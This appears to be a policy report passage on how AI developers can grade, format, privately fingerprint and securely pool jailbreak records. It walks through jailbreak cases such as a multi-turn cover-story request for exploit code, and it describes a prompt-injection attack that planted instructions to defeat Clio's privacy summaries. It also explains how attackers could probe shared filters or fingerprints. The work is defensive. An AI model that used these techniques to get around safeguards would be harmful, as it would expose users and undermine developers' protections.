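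The one-way rule is still a good idea because an inflated score wastes some engineers' time, while one that is too low might leave hospitals exposed. The rule also stops a company from lowering an embarrassing score after the calculation. But a company that grades reports about its own models can still argue about the scores that go into the calculation, and it will be tempted to give capability gain a zero because that alone decides the outcome.

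### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the logging program Log4j, which a great many companies had built into their software. Security teams learned of the flaw in December 2021 and spent weeks looking for affected systems.

In two of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak makes a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool or model can find it. The capability gain is large. If the technique finds only this vulnerability, it scores 0 for breadth, but Anthropic lets graders raise the result for outputs such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

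In the third example, someone uses a jailbreak to make a present-day model find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero, grading stops, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in each example, but what other tools can do differs.

This is the right way to measure the harm a jailbreak adds, but the score depends heavily on what the finder chose to demonstrate. A technique that a researcher tests on Log4Shell today, perhaps to avoid causing trouble, would score zero even if it could also make the model find flaws nobody knows about. The grader should try the technique on harder tasks before accepting a zero.

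The scale might have narrowed the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic argued that other models could produce the same exploit demonstration, which amounts to claiming zero capability gain. Officials could have answered by showing that the other models failed, or that the technique also worked on harder targets. Both sides could have tested those claims, which would have been better than arguing over the word "serious".

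### Scores that change after sharing

As the Frontier Model Forum noted in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an ability that counts as advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. An attack scored CJS-3 in July 2026 could deserve a CJS-0 by 2028. The ban on lowering a score wouldn't prevent this, because a new assessment starts from a new baseline, as in the Log4Shell examples. Each shared score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader compared, and someone has to regrade old records.

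Discoverability moves in the opposite direction because techniques spread. If Anthropic shares a secret jailbreak with five other companies, hundreds of employees may eventually be able to read it. A strict grader might then raise its discoverability score, making the jailbreak look more dangerous even though Anthropic shared it to make people safer. The simplest remedy is to keep the score unchanged while the technique stays inside the group, and to regrade the technique if it leaks.

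Transferable jailbreaks cause a worse problem. Suppose one technique unlocks the same hacking abilities in Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic could say that attackers gain nothing, because they could jailbreak ChatGPT instead, and OpenAI could say the same about Claude. Both would record a zero, although an attacker who knew the technique would have abilities that neither company offers openly. Graders should exclude from the baseline any model that provides the help only when jailbroken.

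A score also depends on both the technique and the model. A jailbreak that makes Fable 5 do expert work may get nothing useful from a small model, so a jailbreak that Anthropic rates CJS-3 could be CJS-0 for the company that receives it. Anthropic would help the recipient more by sending the four separate scores, because the recipient could keep the discoverability score and work out the capability gain itself.

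The risk from a jailbreak also depends on how customers use the model. Resilient Cyber compares a customer-service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's live systems, where the same jailbreak creates a very different risk. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft takes a similar view and thinks a company should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, instead of by the technique alone. Anthropic can't know how every customer has set up its model, so customers have to do some of this grading themselves.

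### The Forum's revision

The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write it. The Forum's framework also covers only cyber jailbreaks, uses four scores and a moving baseline, and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical.

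Each score runs from 0 to 3. The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should help fix the main oddity of Anthropic's sum, which can give a high rating to a jailbreak that offers very little just because it is public and easy to use.

The two scales measure capability gain differently. Anthropic gives its top score for expert-level help, while the Forum gives its top score when the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be with no safeguards. If a moderately capable model could do something that other tools couldn't, a jailbreak that fully unlocked it might therefore get the Forum's top score but not Anthropic's.

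The Forum gives its lowest score for ease of discovery to jailbreaks that take a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find. Anthropic can also give its lowest score to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret. The Forum's wording suits a shared pool better, because telling another developer about a jailbreak doesn't make it easier for an outsider to find.

Definitions of breadth vary even more. A jailbreak gets the Forum's top score for scope if it works without redesign on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. Timm and colleagues' 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak applies within a single area. CNAS (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, potentially in unrelated fields. A jailbreak that worked on a third of malware requests and a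 third of requests to find vulnerabilities could get the Forum's top score and still miss Timm and colleagues' threshold. A developer that receives a jailbreak labelled "universal" should therefore ask what the sender tested.

The Forum is taking comments on the new framework until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. It also warns that a jailbreak rated zero can still be harmful, and that the company should deal with it under its ordinary policies.

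OWASP has a rival project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by the middle of the year. It covers jailbreaks and other problems such as data poisoning. Resilient Cyber would like OWASP or a similar body to own the jailbreak scale, because companies that maintain a score for their own products will struggle to make it credible. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, so he also has a stake, but the argument is sound. The Forum's member companies could get much of the same credibility by letting an outside body approve changes to the scale.

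He also warns against relying too much on any single score. Studies of software flaws found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone worked about as well as choosing at random, and the American cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on CVSS. The agency now also considers, among other factors, whether attackers are already using a flaw. Developers could easily add that to a jailbreak record, because their logs show how often people try the technique.

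### Scoring by the answer

Mozilla's bug bounty for AI models, 0DIN, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10 based on how many vendors and models they affect, how easily someone can adapt them to other subjects, and how dangerous the answers are, according to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*. It is the only scale discussed here that directly rewards jailbreaks that work across companies' models, which is the information members of a sharing pool need most.

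0DIN scores the answers by checking how much forbidden material the model produced in a set of standard tests. 0DIN's *JEF framework expansion* lists seven tests: two on illegal drugs, two on chemical and biological weapons, one on misuse of gene editing and two on copyright, including one for reproducing Harry Potter. Each test gives a score from 0 to 100.

Vague answers lose points, so a confident but useless response should score low. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* sets the bounty threshold at 70% on its drug test, but suggests a much lower one, such as 20%, for judging whether a safeguard works. The difference is reasonable because a company should pay for a strong jailbreak, but it should worry about its safeguards long before the model gives out most of a recipe.

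Fixed tests make results easier to repeat, although an answer can score well on a checklist by mentioning the right things even if it gets them wrong. Fixed tests also measure something different from capability gain. A drug recipe that is already widely available online could score well with 0DIN and score zero on a scale built like Anthropic's. A pool could store both results, but averaging them would be a mistake.

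Biology needs a scale of its own, because several of Anthropic's rules work less well there:

- Breadth matters less when a single success could be catastrophic. A technique that gives reliable help with one dangerous virus and nothing else would score 0 for breadth. On the other hand, Anthropic points out that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that has several, and making a biological weapon has many.
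- Capability gain is harder to test. Researchers can run an exploit on a spare computer and compare it with the output of other tools. They can't safely make a pathogen to find out whether one model's instructions are better than another's.
- Ease of weaponisation covers the effort of getting from a prompt to an attack. In biology, much of that effort happens in a laboratory, where skill with chatbots is of little help.

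On a biological scale, specialists could rate how much of the whole process a jailbreak covers and how much expertise the attacker would still need. Grading would depend more on expert opinion than it does in cybersecurity, so it would be especially important to measure how often the experts agree.

### Putting a record in a standard format

Developers also need a file format that each other's software can read. Security companies already have one in STIX, a standard language for threat information. A STIX file consists of separate objects with links between them, so a company can send some parts and hold back others. The teacher's jailbreak might look like this:

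| STIX object | What it would hold |
|---|---|
| Attack pattern | A description of the technique, with its number in ATLAS |
| Indicator | A rule for detecting similar attempts, and the dates when the rule is valid |
| Sighting | When a company saw the attack, and how many times |
| Course of action | The fix, such as retraining a classifier |
| Marking | Who may read each part or pass it on |

STIX suits jailbreaks fairly well because it can already record dates and repeated sightings. But version 2.1, from 2021, has no standard fields for a prompt, the version of a language model or a jailbreak's severity. Companies can add fields, but if Anthropic and Google each invent their own, neither company's software will be able to interpret the other's. The Forum could publish one set of extra fields alongside its rating framework. Those fields should hold the four separate scores, the date, the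 model tested and the tools in the baseline.

A STIX indicator can contain a rule written in another language, such as YARA, which malware analysts use to find suspicious files. NOVA, an open-source tool by the security researcher Thomas Roccia, applies YARA's approach to prompts. A NOVA rule can check for particular words, compare a prompt's meaning with that of an example sentence, or send a question about the prompt to another language model. A rule can also combine these tests, for instance by requiring both a particular word and a similar meaning.

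A word test for the teacher's jailbreak might search for the name of the hospital booking system. It would be fast and use little compute, but he could get past it by describing the system instead of naming it. A test of meaning might flag anyone who claims to teach security and asks for exploit code. It would catch more rewording, but two companies would get different results unless they used the same model to compare meanings and the same cut-off for a match. Asking a language model whether the conversation builds up to a forbidden request is the most flexible test, but the slowest and hardest to reproduce.

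Any of these tests could miss the attack if applied to one message at a time, since the teacher spread his request over eight. The rule should specify how much of the conversation to check. The recipient should also try the rule on its own traffic before using it to block anything, because some of the people it flags really will teach computer security.

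## Can attack patterns be shared without sharing users' words?

A detection rule for the teacher's jailbreak could easily quote what he typed, and the company that receives the rule may want to see the rest of what he typed before trusting the rule. Security companies avoid this problem with malware by exchanging hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical copies of a virus have the same hash, so a company can look for the virus on its own machines without receiving an infected customer's files.

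Exact hashes work for prompts only when attackers copy them exactly, because changing one comma produces a completely different hash. Zhao and colleagues found in WildChat that many attackers do copy prompts, so a shared list of hashes would be an easy way to catch those who don't reword them. A hash also does little to hide a short message, since a recipient can compute the hashes of likely messages and see whether one matches.

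SimHash, a method for finding near-duplicate web pages, gives similar codes to texts that share most of their words. It can still match a text after a few words change, but not after a complete rewrite.

### Embeddings can leak the text

Developers use embeddings to compare prompts by meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often 768 or more, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Companies sometimes store embeddings instead of text because they assume nobody can turn the numbers back into words.

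*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) showed that this assumption was wrong. Its method, Vec2Text, guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the target and corrects the guess, then repeats the process. In its best setting it recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*

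Elaasar and Lopes tried the method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from one OpenAI model's embeddings, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many of them began the same way, but recovering them could still reveal what users asked about their symptoms.

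*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2023 experiments and found that Vec2Text could reconstruct some password-like strings from embeddings but got worse as texts grew longer. Many jailbreaks run to hundreds of words, while a harmless question that a classifier flags by mistake may be a single sentence. Sharing embeddings could therefore expose innocent users more than attackers.

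Vec2Text needs separate training for each embedding model, on about five million examples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents one method that works on all of them without this separate training, and reports recovering sensitive information from over 80% of a set of company emails. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), the known reconstruction attacks need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. This requirement offers little protection in a sharing scheme, because every member must have access to the same model to compare embeddings.

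### How BinaryShield works

Gill and colleagues designed BinaryShield to keep enough of an embedding for matching and discard the rest. When a service flags a prompt, the system goes through five steps:

1. It replaces personal details with general labels. A request to move $5,000 out of John Smith's account becomes a request to move an amount out of a person's account.
2. It computes an embedding of the redacted text.
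3. It keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise.
4. It flips some of these bits at random.
5. It sends the resulting code to the other services, along with facts such as which tools the model used.

A service that receives the code compares it with each code in its own logs and counts the positions where the two differ. This count is the Hamming distance, and the service treats a small enough distance as a match. It reports only the number of matches.

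A setting called α controls the random flips. The system keeps each bit with probability

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

and flips it otherwise. At α = 0 every bit is a coin toss. At α = 2 the system keeps a bit with probability 0.881 and flips it with probability 0.119.

If two services each add noise to the same prompt's 1,024-bit code, the results differ in a given position when exactly one service flipped the bit, which happens with probability 2 × 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.21. The two noisy codes therefore differ in about 215 bits, compared with about 512 for two unrelated random codes, so the match is easy to see. If someone rewords the prompt and 200 bits of its code change before the noise is added, the expected distance rises to about 331, still well short of 512.

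The recipient could distinguish matches more clearly by not adding noise to its own codes, which never leave its servers. The distance for the reworded prompt would then be about 274, while unrelated codes would stay at 512.

### Matching reworded attacks

For their main test, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forum jailbreaks that Shen's team had collected, either by replacing between one and 20 words with synonyms or by paraphrasing the whole prompt. They then tested whether BinaryShield, using 768-bit codes and α = 2, could tell pairs of matching attacks from pairs of unrelated harmless prompts. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of reported matches that are correct with the share of true matches found. A perfect score is 1.

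| Change to the prompt | BinaryShield | SimHash |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words replaced | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Whole prompt paraphrased | 0.94 | 0.77 |

When ten words or fewer were replaced, both methods were nearly perfect. BinaryShield's advantage is therefore largest when an attacker rewrites the whole prompt, which is also when a company most needs help.

A second test mixed the attacks with ordinary WildChat messages. In a collection of 100,000 messages, the closest code belonged to the right attack 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for full embeddings. The right attack was among the five closest codes 92.9% of the time. Searching for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds with codes and 14.52 seconds with full embeddings, because comparing bits is much simpler than multiplying long lists of numbers.

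The researchers call this enterprise scale, but their example of a large organisation handles 100 million queries a day, a thousand times the number in the collection. The result also assumes that each attack has a match in the log. In practice, most codes that a service receives may have no match, and the service has to avoid reporting the nearest harmless prompt as a match.

The first test suggests this could be a serious problem. For paraphrased attacks, BinaryShield found 95% of the true matches, and 92% of the matches it reported were correct. The test had equal numbers of attack pairs and harmless pairs, so BinaryShield must have wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. If an attack's fingerprint matched harmless prompts at the same rate, it would produce about 8,000 false matches in a log of 100,000 harmless prompts. A stricter cut-off would remove most of these but miss more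 reworded attacks. Gill and colleagues chose their cut-offs using the test data, and they warn that the same values may not suit other organisations.

BinaryShield was designed for services within one organisation. The paper's other example is a cloud provider that compares attacks on two of its customers, so one company still runs the whole system. Competitors would have to choose an embedding model that each could run privately. The test with 100,000 messages used a model hosted by OpenAI. Anthropic could not use that model without sending its users' flagged prompts to OpenAI, which the scheme is meant to avoid.

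### One bit and a whole prompt

The random flips provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a noisy result can reveal about the data behind it. For one bit at α = 2, a true 1 is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely as a true 0 to produce a 1 in the fingerprint. A recipient who sees a 1 can make a good guess about the true bit but can't be sure.

However, a prompt has hundreds of bits, and these factors multiply. If the codes of two prompts differ in ten places, one prompt can be up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the other to produce a particular fingerprint. The exponent in this limit is the privacy budget, and over all 1,024 bits it totals 2,048. The 2020 US census had a budget of 19.61, which Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* as an example of the large budgets organisations accept in practice.

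To bring BinaryShield's total privacy budget down to 20, the sender would have to keep each bit with probability 0.505, barely better than a coin toss. In Gill and colleagues' second kind of test, the nearest code was never the right one even at α = 0.1, which adds less noise than a probability of 0.505 would. Hua and colleagues had the same problem in a system for private document search. With a budget of 16 for a whole 256-bit code, random flipping changed 46.1% of the bits, and search quality dropped to 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

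They got about 0.54 by adding noise earlier, before taking the signs. This method's guarantee is narrower, since it strongly protects only small differences between texts and leaves the general subject visible. That suits attack sharing quite well, because the recipient needs to know what kind of attack to look for, but not the details. But a fingerprint of Ana's whole inbox could still show that somebody had written about cancer.

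Repetition weakens the protection further. If a recipient gets three fingerprints of the same prompt, each with fresh noise at α = 2, it can take a majority vote on each bit and recover about 96% of the bits, up from 88% with one fingerprint. Five fingerprints give almost 99%. A developer can prevent this for exact repeats by storing the first noisy fingerprint and sending it again, as Hua and colleagues do. That doesn't fully help Ana, because her assistant summarises a slightly different inbox every morning, so her prompts aren't exact repeats.

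Shorter codes would also reduce the total. On three of four document collections in *Spruce* (2026), a learned 128-bit code gave better search results than a 768-bit code made by keeping only the sign of each number. BinaryShield also keeps only the signs, so it may be sending far more bits than it needs.

### Reconstructing a prompt from its fingerprint

A weak mathematical guarantee doesn't mean that reconstruction is easy, and Gill and colleagues say they didn't test reconstruction. Hua and colleagues tested it on similar codes, and counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was close enough to the original's.

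| What the attacker had | Successful reconstructions |
|---|---|
| Full embedding | 92% |
| 256-bit code without noise | 59% |
| 256-bit code with their own noise | 25% |

One example text described a foundation that promotes bowling in high schools. The attacker recovered a "US Bowling Foundation" from the full embedding, but only something about a bank from the noiseless code. Keeping only the signs therefore helps a good deal, but Gill and colleagues go too far in calling the step irreversible. BinaryShield's codes are at least three times as long as Hua's, so they probably preserve more of the text, though the two systems use different noise and their results may not be comparable.

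The 2023 study suggested that a little noise might be enough against simple attacks, but noise that stops current attacks may not stop later ones. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a program that first learns to remove the noise and then reconstructs the text. On noisy embeddings, it scored about 154% higher than Vec2Text on a standard measure of phrase overlap. That work used full embeddings, and nobody appears to have tried the same approach on BinaryShield's codes.

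A recipient can test a guess about what a user wrote without reconstructing the text. For example, a manager who suspects that an employee asked a chatbot about a particular document can compute the code for the likely question and compare it with the fingerprint. The two will differ in about 122 of 1,024 bits, give or take 20, if the guess is right, and in a number much nearer 512 if it is unrelated. Enough noise to hide a correct guess would also prevent legitimate matches, so privacy has to depend mainly on redaction and limits on access. Whether the code is legally personal data also depends partly on what its recipient can find out.

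### If attackers see the fingerprints

Someone who obtained the shared fingerprints could check their own prompts in the same way. Gill and colleagues assume that attackers never see the fingerprints, which is reasonable for one company's internal systems but riskier for a pool that several companies can read.

Attackers already know when a filter blocks them. With the fingerprints, they could also find out whether a developer had noticed an attack that worked. If they found a close match, they might abandon an account before investigators had linked it to others, or reword the prompt until it no longer resembled anything in the pool. If they found no match, they could keep using the prompt with more confidence.

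Public feeds reach more people but carry the same risk. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a feed of attack signatures for prompt-shield, an open-source security tool, and calls it the only known case of its kind. A digital signature shows that the feed came from its maintainers and that nobody has altered it. But attackers can download the feed too, so it is better suited to attacks that are already public than to ones a developer is still investigating.

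Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the pool on a central server that answers queries about one prompt at a time. The server could limit how many queries each member makes and look for anyone who submits many small variations of the same text. The organization running the server would see every member's queries, so members would need to trust it more than they would trust the operator of a mailing list.

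### What other methods let a recipient do

A fingerprint can show another company that it has seen a similar attack, but it doesn't give the company any text to run on its own model. The alternatives vary widely in whether they provide such text.

| What the recipient gets | What it can do | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | Rerun the attack and train a filter on it | Remaining details identify the writer |
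| Rewritten prompt | Rerun the attack and train a filter on it | The new version copies a private detail |
| Summary of many conversations | Follow trends | A summary describes one person |
| Encrypted matching | Learn whether another company has seen something similar | The match itself reveals something |
| Jointly trained filter | Block attacks that other members have seen | The updates sent during training reveal text |
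| Another company's finished filter | Block attacks at once | The filter has memorised rare text |

### Redacted text

The simplest method is to remove names, addresses and account numbers, which leaves most of the attack intact. But language models that can search the web are good at working out who wrote the remaining text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Using ordinary AI tools, Li linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works and in some cases identified the person interviewed.

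Wen and Li (2026) measured the risk more carefully in *AgentDoxx* by creating 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people. The best systems correctly named the person in 47% to 48% of them. The researchers then masked names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews that had been identifiable. At least one system still identified 85.3% of that sample. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, roughly halving average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

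These interviews are close to a worst case, because the people had public profiles and talked at length about their work. When Wen and Li checked all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, they verified matches for only 43, or 3.4%. Jailbreaks often reveal less about the writer than an interview does. However, in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also identified people from redacted conversations with AI systems. In other tests, they found that models sometimes linked people without being asked.

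The danger is greatest for a long conversation such as the security teacher's. If his cover story is true, his subject, his school's timetable and the software he teaches could together identify him even after the redaction tool has removed his name.

### Rewritten and synthetic prompts

A developer can instead have a language model write a new prompt that uses the same technique but a different story and wording. A recipient can run the new prompt and train a filter on it, much as Peng and colleagues trained filters on variants of a few examples. This seems the best choice for most jailbreaks, because the recipient gets a useful prompt and the developer doesn't have to share the user's own words.

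Gill and colleagues found some evidence that attacks survive rewriting. An automated detector from Microsoft, combined with a small OpenAI model, flagged 80.4% of 500 original attacks and 78.0% of GPT-4o's paraphrases. The paraphrases apparently still looked like attacks, but the test didn't measure how many would still have worked. A developer can check this by running each paraphrase on its own model before sharing it.

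The model that rewrites a prompt may also copy a private detail into the new version, particularly if the detail is part of the trick. A reviewer should therefore compare the two versions, or the developer could give the model only a short description of the technique. Stricter methods generate synthetic text with a mathematical limit on how much any one original can influence the result. They work well for patterns that many people share, but because they are meant to hide what a single person contributed, they may lose a new jailbreak that appears in only one person's conversation.

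### Summaries from Clio

Anthropic's Clio finds patterns in conversations with Claude without showing analysts the conversations. One model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. A second model summarises each remaining group, and another checks the summaries for private information. *Clio* (2024) reports that these steps, applied to 5,000 conversations, reduced private information to undetectable levels.

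*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that got around all of these protections on a local copy of Clio. The researchers planted conversations that resembled a target's and contained instructions for the models that wrote the descriptions and summaries. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The target conversations were artificial, and the attack succeeded less often in larger collections.

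Anthropic has since opened the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers. It reported in August 2026 that outside testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations before a study. They favour systems with formal guarantees, such as Urania. Planting enough conversations in Claude's real traffic would be much harder than in a test, so the practical risk may be small for ordinary usage studies.

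A pool of attack records is a less favourable setting because it is full of text that people wrote to manipulate language models. Some of that text might take control of the model that writes the summaries, even if nobody aimed it at that model. Clio's privacy rule also hinders early warning, because an attack seen in only ten conversations would normally be in a group too small to keep. Google could learn from summaries, as from simple counts, that translated jailbreaks were becoming more common at Anthropic, but not how to block them.

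### Encrypted matching

Private set intersection lets two parties find which items they have in common without revealing the others. Google Chrome uses a related technique to warn people about leaked passwords. Basic private set intersection finds only exact matches, so it misses reworded prompts, as hash matching does.

Matching by meaning takes more computing. In Hua and colleagues' system, someone searching a company's documents sends a noisy binary code, which the company uses to choose a list of candidates. The searcher also sends an encrypted embedding, and the company scores the candidates against it without being able to read it. The searcher can then open only a fixed number of the documents. Searching a million passages took 0.82 seconds over an ordinary connection with a powerful server. That would be fast enough to check a few thousand suspicious prompts a day but too slow to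 check every message. The system also depends on the company following the rules.

If OpenAI used a system like this to check a new jailbreak against Anthropic's logs, it could learn whether Anthropic had seen the attack without showing Anthropic the prompt. That would help the two companies measure how far the attack had spread. But a company that has never seen the attack, which is often the one that most needs a warning, has nothing to search for.

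### Shared training and finished filters

In federated training, each company trains a copy of the same filter on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting parameter changes. The coordinator combines these changes and returns an improved filter to every company. Google could then block an attack that only Anthropic had seen, without receiving the prompt.

Those changes can reveal some of the training text. Encryption can hide each company's contribution so that the coordinator sees only the total, but a total from six members hides much less than one from thousands. Encryption also makes sabotage harder to trace, and Huang and colleagues showed that a few misleading records can do a lot of damage. All the members would have to use the same kind of filter, although their products and definitions of an attack differ. For a small group of companies with large staffs, exchanging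 a few rewritten prompts would be much simpler.

One developer could also train a filter by itself and give the others a copy. They could use it the same day, and it would reveal little about individual users if it only gave each prompt a score. But they couldn't see which attacks it was trained on, so they would have trouble working out why it blocked a harmless request. An attacker who obtained a copy could test prompts against it in private until one passed. The developer could prevent that by keeping the filter on its own servers, but the other companies would then have to send the developer their users' messages to check.

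## Who may see pooled attack data, and for what use?

Rewriting a jailbreak protects the privacy of the person who first typed it, but the new version still has to work, so a pool of rewritten attacks would be just as useful to a criminal as the originals. Someone who stole one developer's records would mostly learn how to attack that developer's models, while a shared pool could reveal how to attack Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and which attacks nobody had fixed yet.

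### Leaks of software flaws

There appears to be no public record of a leak from a pool of jailbreaks, but collections of software flaws have leaked several times, through break-ins and through people who had permission to read them.

In 2015, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, announced that an intruder had read restricted entries in its bug tracker, including 53 about severe flaws. Mozilla had fixed most of these flaws before the intruder learned of them, but it believed the intruder had used one of the others to attack Firefox users. The intruder probably got in with a password that an authorised user had also used on another website.

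Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes. In 2012, it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from this programme for breaking the confidentiality agreement, after attack code based on the shared material appeared online. In 2025, after a wave of attacks on its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese members working attack code and offered them written descriptions instead.

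A leak of jailbreaks might be easier to contain than a leak of Firefox vulnerabilities, because Anthropic can update a classifier on its own servers within days, while Mozilla has to wait for users to install a new version. Open-weight models are an exception.

### Dangerous answers and misuse by members

A jailbreak transcript with correct instructions for making a nerve agent stays dangerous for as long as anyone keeps it, even after the developer fixes the jailbreak.

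Members could also misuse the pool, for instance by using a rival's transcripts to train a model to hack, or by telling customers which developer's safeguards fail most often. Neither use is among the nine that the Frontier Model Forum permits.

A member could also report a rival to a regulator, a particular worry since the Fable 5 affair. But banning all such reports would be a mistake, because the public is safer if someone tells the government about a weapons jailbreak that a company has ignored for months. A fairer rule would require the member to warn the rival first and wait for an agreed period before reporting.

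### Controls on access

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Storing prompts apart from outputs | A thief getting the method and the dangerous answers in one break-in | The thief running a stolen prompt on a model that still has the weakness |
| Access tiers | An engineer who works on malware opening a biology jailbreak | Misuse by the few people with access |
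| Traffic Light Protocol | A recipient passing a record on by mistake | A deliberate leak |
| Use limits | A member openly training its model on a rival's answers | Staff remembering what they have read |
| Audit logs | Someone copying hundreds of records unnoticed | Damage before anyone checks the log |
| Deletion dates | Dangerous answers piling up for years | Someone keeping a secret copy |
| Querying instead of copying | Every member holding the whole pool | A break-in at the central server |

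The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of labels that security teams use to show how widely recipients may share information. A red record is only for the individuals who receive it. Amber lets recipients share a record with colleagues and clients who need to know, while "amber+strict" keeps it inside their organisation. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication. Amber would allow too much sharing of a working jailbreak, because Microsoft alone has a vast number of clients. Amber+strict would suit the jailbreak prompt itself, and a general description could become green once the flaw is fixed. The labels don't restrict how recipients use a record, so members still need limits on use.

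In 2022, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, used audit logs to identify an employee who had taken researchers' reports and was trying to collect bounties on them. After a customer complained, HackerOne found from the logs that only one employee had opened all the reports in question. It cut off the employee's access within a day, but by then the employee had been able to read reports for more than two months.

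With query access, Google could send its filter to the pool's server, which would run it against the stored attacks and report how many the filter missed. Google could also train the filter there without its engineers reading the prompts. Either way, Google would have to trust the server's operator with the filter.

A pool could keep prompts for years, because old attacks remain useful as tests. It could delete most of the harmful answers once a specialist has graded them, but it would have to keep some for developers whose filters check what a model writes.

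The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges secure and confidential. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points out that very few details of how the exchange works are public. The Forum could publish its rules on access and deletion without helping an attacker much.

### What competitors may exchange under American law

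American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. The authorities usually judge exchanges of information by the "rule of reason", which means comparing competition under the agreement with the competition there would be without it.

The most relevant official guidance is the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*. The agencies look at why companies are sharing, what they share, and whether the exchange is likely to harm competition. They consider sharing technical threat data unlikely to do so. A code that identifies a virus helps another company block it, but doesn't help the two companies raise prices. Most jailbreaks are similar, since knowing that a particular cover story fools Gemini doesn't help OpenAI set prices.

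The statement relies on a case from 2000, in which the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, wanted energy companies to exchange information on security weaknesses and, eventually, on attacks as they happened. The Justice Department did not object, as long as the companies shared only security information and didn't discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

The last condition could cause problems for AI developers. A jailbreak of an unreleased model shows rivals what that model can do, while a jailbreak of a model already on sale reveals little about future products. A warning about a new model's hacking ability, which the Forum's exchange also covers, may be well justified on safety grounds, but it also gives competitors commercial information. Members could reduce the risk by describing the danger without giving a release date or other test results.

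The 2014 statement deals with threats to computer networks, so a jailbreak for biological weapons falls outside its wording, though most of its reasoning still applies. It also takes its general approach from guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the agencies withdrew in December 2024. The agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

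Agreeing on what to do with the data carries more antitrust risk than exchanging it. No court appears to have ruled on any of the examples below, but general antitrust principles suggest how one might rule.

| What the developers do | How it would probably look under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Exchange a jailbreak and a rule for detecting it | Usually defensible, because the information is technical |
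| Use the same severity scale, while each decides what to fix | Usually defensible, because each company still makes its own choices |
| Agree to refuse the same borderline coding requests | Risky, because customers can't switch to a more permissive model |
| Agree to offer hacking-capable models only to approved customers | Risky, because the companies are limiting supply together |
| Agree to close the same person's accounts | Risky, because it is a joint refusal to serve a customer |
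| Tell each other which large customers they have | Risky, because it could help them divide the market |

Anthropic could tell OpenAI that an account had used a weapons jailbreak, but OpenAI should decide by itself whether to close the person's OpenAI account. Companies can't use safety as a general defense under antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A joint refusal to explain nerve agents is very unlikely to lead to a prosecution, because there is no legitimate market for the explanation. A joint refusal to help find software flaws would be riskier, because many programmers have a lawful need for that help.

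### Whether developers need an exemption

Some developers want more legal certainty. Anthropic asked in 2024 for guidance on permissible safety cooperation, and Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation. The 2015 Act already provides an antitrust exemption for cooperation against cyberattacks, but it is uncertain whether the exemption covers jailbreaks.

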